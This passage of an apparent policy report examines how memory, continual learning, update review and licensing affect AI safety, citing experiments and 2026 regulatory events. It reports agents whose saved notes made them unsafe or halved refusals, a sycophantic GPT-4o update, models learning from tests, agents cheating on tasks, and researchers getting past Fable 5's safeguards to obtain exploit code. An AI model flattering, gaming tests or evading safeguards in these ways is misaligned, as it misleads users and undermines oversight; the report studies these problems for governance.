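**Session resets** clear everything between sessions, so each one starts from the baseline. In Han and colleagues' experiment, a reset would return the model to the behavior reported in the "no history" columns. Resets have to clear saved notes too. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, the claims carried over through the notes even though the conversation was wiped before every follow-up. Resets also don't prevent change during a session. Five easy problems were enough to alter tool use, and an agent may work on one job for days.

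**Size caps** limit how much a system may store, or how much it may retrieve for one task. Zhao and colleagues' results support a cap on retrieval, because their GPT-4o agent behaved unsafely more often when it retrieved more entries per task, even though each entry was harmless. A cap can't stop a single influential memory, like that of the refund. A cap on storage also forces the system to discard some entries, and *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that it may discard safety notes first. A system that ranks notes by usefulness may drop a reminder never to run a user's code outside a protected environment, because the reminder seems irrelevant to most tasks.

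**Expiry** deletes notes after a set time. Zhao and colleagues provide some indirect support for it. Unsafe behaviour in their agents rose early and never returned to its starting level, even in runs of more than 800 steps, so this kind of drift evidently doesn't wear off by itself. But age is a poor guide to harm. A two-year-old note about a penicillin allergy is worth keeping, while yesterday's note that a user hates criticism may not be. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on when models should forget, focuses on relevance instead. One failure it covers is a stored belief influencing the answer to a question that calls for neutral facts. For example, a user's politics shouldn't affect an explanation of inflation, however recent the note is. Bad ideas can also outlast the notes they came from if the agent's answers go back into memory, as they do in MemEvoBench.

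**Approval of writes** means checking information from a conversation before the agent saves it to memory. Mao and colleagues tried a simple version on one model, MiniMax-M3, by firmly telling it not to save the claim. In Hermes-Agent, the share of runs with a saved claim fell from 22.8% to 14.2%, and the failure rate fell from 35.3% to 29.3%, about the same as in runs where the agent had saved nothing. A milder warning reduced failures only to 33.6%.

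A human approver might do better than an instruction, but approval takes time. Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, suggests that manual approval can work for one or two agents but that 10 to 100 agents need more autonomy. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but more agents do require more approvals. More seriously, an approver can only reject notes that look wrong. The notes that halved Qwen3-Coder's refusal rate were about fixing software, and most reviewers would have approved all of them.

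**Readable text** means storing memories in ordinary language instead of in numbers that only the model can use. People and programs can then inspect and correct what the system has kept, though this prevents nothing by itself. Xie and colleagues gave models a tool for correcting misleading memories before they answered, along with web search for the advice questions. In the third round, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unsafe advice fell from 55.0% to 14.0%, and from 80.0% to 30.0% with biased feedback. A safety reminder in the prompt lowered these rates only to 32.0% and 66.0%.

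The correction tool was less effective on the tool tasks, where Gemini's unsafe rate was still 62.7% in the third round. Most models also got worse at spotting misleading entries as the rounds went on, so errors in a readable memory can still go unnoticed. In a more elaborate memory system called A-MEM, the correction tool raised Qwen3-32B's third-round unsafe rate on these tasks from 72.3% to 84.3%.

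**Rollback** restores an earlier version of the memory or removes a particular entry. Mao and colleagues compared several ways of retracting a claim that might already be in the notes. The table shows how often MiniMax-M3 still relied on the claim when follow-up questions were on the same subject.

| Correction before the follow-up | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
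| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| The agent treats every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Correcting the note worked better than telling the agent about the mistake. About three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards, so deletion can't explain most of the improvement. Perhaps it came from having the correction beside the claim in the notes. General distrust of memory worked best here, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. When Shao and colleagues told Qwen3-Coder to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, its refusal rate recovered from 54.4% to only 66.9%.

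To restore an earlier version, an operator has to know when things went wrong. For the customer service agent, the logs pointed to one refund between rounds 50 and 60, so an operator could go back to round 50. If the trouble comes from hundreds of individually harmless notes, there is no single point where it began, and the operator has to choose how much useful memory to give up.

### Why some changes are easier to undo

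The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes bounded, legible updates from unbounded, opaque ones. An update process is unbounded if it can take a system arbitrarily far from the version tested before release. It is opaque if people can't read what the system has learned. Both are matters of degree. Notes in a text file are usually legible, and a size limit helps keep them bounded. Weights that change with every conversation are typically both unbounded and opaque.

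If a system learns only through notes, its original model stays unchanged. Deleting all the notes restores exactly the system that was tested, and deleting a single note shows how that note affected the system's behavior. A filter can also check the notes directly, so no one has to infer what the system retained from what it saw.

A developer who keeps a copy of the old weights can restore them as well, but this discards everything the model has learned since, including the parts worth keeping. Removing a single bad habit from the weights would avoid that loss, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this to brain surgery, whereas removing a note is like deleting a document. Shao and colleagues' extra safety training had weak results, which fits that comparison.

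It may be possible to make learning in the weights more reversible. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests holding back each update until a monitor has approved the output it came from, and predicts little loss of capability. The Oxford initiative mentions "drift bounds", which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its tested state and trigger a new evaluation if it went beyond that. Neither idea is ready for use, and the second depends on a good measure of distance.

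Bounded updates can still have large effects. Qwen3-Coder's weights never changed, its notes were in plain text, and deleting them would have restored the original system. With the notes in place, however, it refused only about half of the harmful requests it received. Bounded, legible memory lets a developer fix a problem the same day they discover it, but doesn't make the problem easier to discover. Text files are also easy to copy, so shared memory can carry a problem from one instance to another.

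### The price of keeping a system still

Limits on learning make a system less useful. According to Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a correction rarely lasts beyond the incident that prompted it, and the system is often no better on day 500 than on day one. The Oxford initiative gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant, trained in January, that doesn't know about software libraries released in March and repeats a mistake its users have corrected a hundred times. A frozen model can use web search to look up the new libraries, but it needs some form of memory to stop repeating the mistake.

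Freezing weights and limiting memory can mean giving up considerable performance. The Decoder describes MetaClaw, a system from four US universities that turns an agent's failures into rules for its prompt. It also updates the agent's weights when the user is away, based on their calendar, keyboard activity and sleeping times. In tests, this brought a weaker model close to the level of a much stronger one. A company that forbids such learning may have to pay for a bigger model to get the same results.

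Keeping memory but making it safer can make agents less useful. When Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusing harmful tasks, their agents' safety declined much less, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. Freezing also preserves the flaws a system had at release. In Mao and colleagues' tests with Hermes-Agent, answers relied on the user's claim in 70.8% of runs with GPT-5.5 and in 15.2% with its successor, GPT-6 Sol. Customers who stayed with GPT-5.5 for stability would also have kept its greater reliance on users' claims.

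For these reasons, companies will be tempted to relax the limits. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that Google is exploring whether models can keep learning after training ends. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it somewhat unlikely that AI companies will publicly release systems with unbounded, opaque updates, especially if readable memory is good enough for most office work. But it expects open-source developers to release such systems once the technique is widespread. If these systems prove much more capable, commercial developers may feel they have to follow.

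The essay also describes a possible compromise, in which companies let models learn freely on internal research and release tested snapshots to everyone else. Outside users would still get a model that stays fixed between releases. But people working with the internal version would not have that protection, and some of the most difficult and consequential work might happen there.

### When users move and the systems don't

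Even if every system is under the strictest limits, people can still switch from a safer system to a less safe one, as in the example of the three frozen assistants.

MemEvoBench includes figures for two models with frozen weights and no memory. On the first round of advice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers 27.3% of the time and Qwen3-32B 50.5%. If half of all advice questions moved from Gemini to Qwen, perhaps because Qwen was cheaper, the average rate of unsafe advice would rise by 11.6 percentage points.

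## Reviewing updates before they reach users

Few developers keep a system unchanged for long, because freezing it also preserves its flaws. They check each new version before it replaces the old one. In terms of the Price equation, this review lets the internal term move but is meant to keep it from moving in a bad direction.

### From a proposed change to a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after a pre-release review failed, is one of the more detailed public descriptions of such a review. It explains how the company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. In the year after GPT-4o launched in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name.

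An update begins as a set of adjustments to training. Engineers test many of these independently, then combine them into a single candidate model. They train the candidate on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning, using rewards for qualities such as being correct, being safe and pleasing users. The weight given to each reward shapes how the model behaves.

Automated tests then assess the candidate's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff also talk to the model to see whether anything seems wrong, which OpenAI informally calls a vibe check. Safety tests can block a launch, but in April 2025 they focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but it used those results mostly to track progress. If the candidate passes, a small group of users gets it in an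 A/B test, which compares their ratings and usage with those of people on the old version.

The developer then moves users to the new version in stages and watches for trouble. Each stage limits how many people a bad update can reach. If something goes wrong, the developer can roll back to the previous version, provided it has kept a working copy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that went wrong combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably encouraged sycophancy too.

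The candidate did well on most of the automated tests, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like it. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to release the update.

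The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could tell something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. That took about 24 hours. According to the company's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

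A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have revealed the problem any sooner. One per cent of 500 million people is five million, enough to detect even a small rise in flattery if reviewers measure it, but the A/B test measured what users liked. Any review that relies on user preference has this weakness, because the same preference that leads people to switch from a blunt assistant to a flattering one can also help a flattering update pass.

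OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

Rollback worked fairly well here because the fault showed within days and OpenAI still had the earlier version of the model. But a rollback can't undo decisions people have already made on a chatbot's advice, and it doesn't remove notes the system saved about its users while the faulty version was running. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this was common.

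### Twenty small steps

The April update changed ChatGPT so much that users noticed over a weekend. A series of small changes is harder to catch. Suppose an assistant praises weak work 5% of the time, and its developer rejects any update that raises this rate by more than one percentage point. If twenty updates in a row each add 0.8 points, all of them pass and the rate reaches 21%. With a five-hour update cycle like Cursor's, this would take just over four days.

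That assumes the developer can measure each step exactly, which is expensive. For a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of runs needed on each version is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two versions. The first step, from 5% to 5.8%, takes about 12,500 runs per version. The last, from 20.2% to 21%, takes about 40,000, because results vary more by chance when the rate is closer to 50%. But comparing the final version with the original, 21% against 5%, takes only about 65 runs each. The overall rise is twenty times as large as a single step, and the number of runs needed falls with the square of the difference.

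The developer could also detect the rise before the twentieth update. With 500 runs per version, comparing the sixth update, when the rate has reached 9.8%, with the original would have about an 80% chance of detecting it.

Small changes add up this quickly only if they are mostly in the same direction. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the rate by 0.8 points, the typical change after twenty updates would be about 3.6 points instead of 16. But successive updates often share a cause. A developer that keeps rewarding whatever users like will probably keep pushing its model towards flattery.

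OpenAI's models developed a sillier habit through a shared cause of this kind. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how they increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which the company didn't find especially alarming. The rise was even bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time the company traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so it used the word almost 80 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT did.

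A reward meant to encourage OpenAI's Nerdy personality favoured answers that mentioned creatures, and the habit spread to conversations where users had not chosen that personality. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the training data for GPT-5.5, and notes that a verbal habit can reinforce itself when a model's own answers become training data. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had.

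A simple word count would have revealed the 175% rise in uses of the word "goblin" before launch, but nobody had thought to run one. Comparing an update with a baseline works only for behaviours that somebody has decided to measure, and in April 2025 OpenAI wasn't measuring flattery either.

### Which version to compare with

If each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one, a series of approvals can end with a drug that is much worse than the first. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep, and they knew about it before AI developers had to deal with the same problem. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines how it could happen with medical software that learns.

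Under one scheme, an update is acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a small margin worse on any other. However, two acceptable updates can together leave a product worse on every measure. With a margin of one point, one update could gain 0.1 points of accuracy and lose 0.8 points of candour, and the next could gain 0.1 points of candour and lose 0.8 points of accuracy. Both would pass, but the product would have lost 0.7 points on each measure.

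Feng and colleagues rightly require evidence that an update isn't worse by more than the margin. If a reviewer blocked an update only when a test showed that it was worse, a small and sloppy test would let nearly everything through. In the flattery example, with a one-point margin and about 7,500 runs per version, an update that changed nothing would pass about 80% of the time. One that added 0.8 points would pass only about 8% of the time, but a developer who submitted a dozen such updates would still probably get at least one through.

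The outcome of a review also depends on which earlier version the update is compared with. Comparing each update with the latest approved version encourages progress but lets small declines add up. Comparing it with the original prevents the product from falling far below its starting point but allows it to lose later gains. If the developer had cut flattery from 5% to 2%, a later update could raise it to nearly 6% and still pass. Feng and colleagues propose comparing each update with every version approved so far, so that the best earlier version sets the standard.

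Mistakes also accumulate over repeated tests. Twenty independent tests that each have a 5% chance of approving a bad update have a 64% chance of approving at least one. The stricter policies therefore set a limited allowance for error, and each test uses part of it. Under one of the policies, the developer gets that part back after a set period. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under the simpler policies, while the stricter ones kept it under control without blocking many real improvements.

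These guarantees assume that the patients and the data stay much the same. When conditions change so often that a version that looks worse this month looks better the next, it is hard even to define a wrong approval. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) is about finding approval rules that still limit errors as conditions shift. For chatbots, a partial solution is to run the old and new versions on the same current questions, so that a change in what users ask isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

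Comparing an update with the version it started from takes little effort, but it isn't yet standard practice. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updates to self-driving software, compares itself with three other driving benchmarks and protocols, none of which scores updates against the starting version or counts the individual cases that got worse. Such a count is useful because an update can improve average performance while failing in situations that the old version handled well.

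### What the law counts as a change

A legal duty to review updates covers only what the law defines as an update. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out that some approaches to regulation treat an AI model as a finished product with fixed abilities. The definitions in current and proposed laws mostly treat models this way.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would require developers of the most powerful models to publish a report before or when they deploy a model that is new or includes a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, and gives releasing the weights and adding a feature as examples. This definition is somewhat circular, since someone has to judge that a new assessment is necessary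 before the change counts as substantial. The Department of Commerce would have 180 days to write clearer criteria, and large developers would have to describe how they decide whether a change qualifies.

An update like the one to GPT-4o might not qualify, because it changed how the model behaved and not how OpenAI deployed it. Even if it did, flattery is far from the catastrophic risks the bill covers, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Assessments required by another provision could detect gradual change. The largest developers would need a licensed outside organisation to assess their handling of catastrophic risk and report at least every six months, whether or not they had released an update. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill lets developers make the initial decision to deploy a dangerous model, and that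 the bill's limits on state AI laws would never expire.

California's SB 53 already has a similar rule, which requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Large developers explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what is substantial. The law covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Wilf-Townsend objects that such thresholds become less reliable if models can gain abilities through use after their initial training.

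The European Union's AI Act is stricter, but only for high-risk systems, such as many medical devices. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Article 43(4) exempts planned changes that the provider described in the original assessment. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the description has to be, so a vague one could cover a lot of later change unless the assessor objects.

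The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of the same idea, called the predetermined change control plan. According to *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI*, a device manufacturer states in advance what will change, how, and what evidence it will need before releasing the update. The FDA can then approve the plan along with the device.

Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, was updated this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original. The manufacturer also compared the new version's results for subgroups of patients with the previous version's, and used no patient's data in more than one stage of training and testing. Combining a fixed standard with a check against the previous version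 makes it much harder for small losses to add up.

Whether accumulated memory counts as a change under these rules is open to interpretation. The table gives the reading that seems most natural.

| Rule | Would accumulated memory count? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Adding a memory feature might count, but the notes saved afterwards probably wouldn't | Bill, not law |
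| SB 53 | Probably not, since saving notes doesn't produce a modified version of the model | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | Possibly, if the notes affect compliance and the provider didn't plan for them | Law since 2024, but its high-risk rules for medical devices won't apply before August 2027 |
| FDA change control plans | Yes, if the notes alter the device's results, unless an approved plan covers them | In use |

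The FRONTIER Act's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that its sponsors introduced it on 23 July and that it went to two House committees, and lists no later action. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

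China's medical device regulator has the clearest rule on memory. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a device may not learn while in use and must give the same results for identical inputs. A device whose saved notes changed its answers would break that rule. When a manufacturer retrains a device on new data, the regulator treats the update as major if performance differs significantly from the last registered version. Minor updates don't need registration, so each new update is still compared with that version, and small changes eventually add up to a major one. However, a test with few patients is less likely to find a significant difference, which gives manufacturers an incentive to test fewer patients.

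Strict rules also discourage useful updates. *AEGIS* reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices with machine learning by June 2026, and that marketed devices are generally locked. A locked device can still get worse as patients and equipment change, and the FDA's adverse event database can't capture this decline because it isn't a reportable event. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* discusses adding change control plans to the EU's medical device rules. It notes that these plans cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and makers of innovative devices often can't foresee them.

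### Tests that go out of date

Pre-release test results gradually stop being true of a system that learns as people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this to a half-life and describes how a model's refusals might change. Some users who object when a model refuses a request have good reasons, such as security professionals testing their own company's network. If the model learns from what satisfies users, it may learn that people who object usually have good reasons and, after thousands of conversations, refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it or released an update.

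The initiative suggests that test reports should state how long their results are likely to hold and what would trigger a new test. But a system that learns from every interaction also learns from the tests, so frequent testing could make it better at passing them without making it safer. The initiative also suggests checking a model's internal mechanisms after every batch of learning. This might catch a change before it affects behaviour, but it would need better tools than researchers have now.

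In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues propose testing the path a system takes as it learns. They describe a system by its internal state z, which includes its weights, memory and the current conversation, so the probability of each answer to a question x is p(· | z, x). One round of testing covers a single value of z, but in a system that learns, z changes with every exchange.

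Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long series of interactions in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Some series would follow a script. In others, simulated users would react to the system's answers, or the system would choose its own next task. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause learning while they measured the system's abilities and tendencies, so that it didn't train on the tests. The results would show how often ordinary use leads to bad behaviour and how hard an attacker would have to work to cause it.

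The same records could train a monitor for use after release. The monitor would use a system's current state and the inputs it is about to receive to predict how its behaviour will change, so a company could intervene before an assistant went wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this to testing every system after every change. Such testing works for software that learns one narrow task, but it is impractical when millions of users each have an assistant that learns separately.

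The proposal is a research agenda, and Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that it could fail, because a monitor can make predictions only if similar starting points lead to similar results. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences grow exponentially. If the gap between two nearly identical assistants doubled every session, measuring their starting states ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about three sessions. The case of the customer service agent that collapsed after one generous refund suggests that small events can matter this much, though one case doesn't establish chaos.

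A learning system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and which one it settles into can depend on its early experience. Sandbox runs can reveal a bad pattern but can't rule one out, because the sequence of conversations that leads to it may be too rare to appear in any run. If 300 runs all end well, the true rate of bad endings could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), which would be 10,000 people for an assistant with a million users. This bound also assumes that simulated users resemble real ones.

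Pacchiardi and colleagues think developers can reduce these difficulties through design, by choosing learning methods that pull systems back towards similar behaviour, limiting how much experience a system accumulates, or pausing learning when the monitor's predictions become unreliable. Limiting experience resembles the memory limits that some developers could already apply. These measures would all be voluntary, however, and a developer whose customers want an assistant that adapts quickly has a reason not to adopt them.

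Memory is a sensible place to start because evaluators can easily copy and reset it. Before releasing a new memory feature, a developer could run a year of conversations for each of a few hundred simulated users, then test how each assistant had changed. This wouldn't find every rare failure, but it would probably catch a general drift towards flattery.

### What never comes up for review

Ordinary update review starts when someone proposes a new version, but an AI system can also change without one. Nobody proposes or sets a release date for the notes that accumulate in an agent's memory, or for the programs it writes for itself and reuses. A business customer can also rewrite its assistant's instructions without the developer reviewing the result. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators may eventually want to examine individual instances or control how developers allow their models to change.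 Examining instances could mean reading people's private conversations with their assistants.

Reviewing updates also doesn't catch increased use of a system that has already passed review. For example, customers may switch from a careful agent to one that cheats more. The legal definitions of modification don't mention increased use either.

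## Licensing systems before deployment

A regulator who fears that customers will move to a worse AI system can try to keep that system out of use through licensing. Under a licensing scheme, a developer may not release a system until an authority has examined and approved it. In the Price equation, a refusal sets that system's share of use to zero, but it does not prevent the licensed systems from changing.

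### How a licence works

The developer normally applies for the licence, because it holds the weights and can alter the system if the system fails. The authority, or a laboratory it appoints, then tests the system for whatever the rules list. Many laws require developers to test their models and publish something about the results, but licensing also gives the authority the power to refuse deployment.

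The rules also have to define what a licence covers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use and Mythos 5 has fewer. A licence for the model would cover both, but if licences applied to whole systems, each would need its own. The same choice arises when a company builds a customer service agent on a licensed model and adds its own instructions and memory.

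A licence can expire on a set date, lapse when the developer makes a substantial modification, or last until the authority revokes it. An open-ended licence is much less suitable for an assistant with a growing memory than for a product that stays the same.

OpenAI supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank. Lawmakers have since settled on weaker requirements. The laws and codes it compares mostly require developers to assess risks, reduce them and publish a safety framework. Legislators in New York and California each removed compulsory testing by outsiders from a bill before the governor signed it, though Illinois kept the requirement. The American bills also cover only catastrophic risks, so a licence built on their definitions wouldn't test for flattery.

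### The United States in 2026

No American statute requires a licence to release a general-purpose AI model. But in the summer of 2026, the federal government decided when the public could use two companies' newest models.

The change of course began in April, when Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos because it was so good at finding flaws in software. The White House started to consider reviewing such models before release. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly did so after calls from his former AI czar David Sacks and others in the technology industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14. The signed version allows 30 (BGR, 2026, *Artificial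 Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*).

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House order that Trump signed on 2 June, tells agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government. The order states that nothing in the section on these measures authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, so on paper a developer could decline to take part and still release its model.

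Ten days later, on 12 June, the government blocked two Anthropic models by other means. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a few partners working on cyberdefence. The government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time.

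The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, sending Fable 5's users to other models did little to reduce the behaviour that worried the government.

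Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often, and these then go to Opus 4.8. A measure meant to control which systems people could use therefore changed how one of them behaved. Under this report's convention for updates, users who returned to Fable 5 experienced a change within a system.

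The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence to export the models, according to *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. According to the letter, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. Lutnick said in a public statement, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that the two sides had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the government had no approval process.

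OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of trusted partners. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had told the government about the partners' participation. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news site Yicai, says that officials also had to approve the partners one by one. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

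The voluntary framework that the June order called for was due on 1 August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House had met the deadline but would not disclose what was in the framework or when companies would use it. Representatives of more than ten companies went through it with officials on 4 August, and some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. According to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, the framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. It therefore leaves out the systems that are hardest to recall. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still hadn't published the framework.

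Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the arrangement soft compliance. She argues that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. The events of June support her view. OpenAI accepted the government's request two weeks after Anthropic had lost access to its entire market for the same models, and OpenAI very likely knew about that loss.

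On 29 September the leading developers signed another voluntary accord at the White House, this time agreeing to police themselves. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement as of early December.

### A licence to train

Anthropic concluded that government involvement in releases should rest on published law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined five principles for possible legislation, covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor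 desirable.

In *AI*, a newsletter commentary on the essay, Parekh (2026) describes how these principles would work. Developers would have to assess every frontier model from the time it starts training or internal use. Government agencies, or companies they license, would test models for biological and cybersecurity dangers, loss of control, and national security risks. The government could block a release or stop a training run inside the company. To control the pace of development, a qualified agency would hold back models that reached certain levels of capability without matching safeguards. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secretive.

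Parekh describes the power to stop training as something close to "a license to train", which would cover a gap left by a licence to release. A company can use a powerful model for months on its own research before releasing it, and a release licence protects nobody inside the company during that time. Amodei's plan would also impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

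| | June order and August framework | Export controls of June | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | Not on paper | Yes | Yes |
| Systems covered | Closed models with strong cyber abilities | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Frontier models, including those in internal use |
| What prompts action | A classified test of cyber abilities | A report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards | Tests for several severe risks |
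| Who can refuse | Nobody, on paper | The federal government | The federal government |
| What it can stop | Nothing, on paper | Use by foreign nationals | Training and release |

None of the three covers an assistant's ordinary values, such as how readily it flatters or how often it cheats on office tasks. A licensing authority could add such tests, but it would have to decide how much flattery is too much, and there is no agreed answer.

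### Capture and overreach

Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argues that a large company with one family of models can spread the fixed costs of audits and evaluators over billions of dollars in sales, while a small firm that makes custom models for businesses can't. VandeHei and Allen mention the usual reply, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove the safeguards.

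The strength of the objection depends on where the threshold lies. In October, Sacks criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his fear that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. That is a fair objection to a fixed number, because ordinary companies will reach it as computing gets cheaper. But Sacks also said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. A threshold based on what a model can do, which is the kind Amodei prefers for setting the pace, would come closer to meeting that condition. Somebody would still have to test a small company's model to find out whether it exceeded the threshold.

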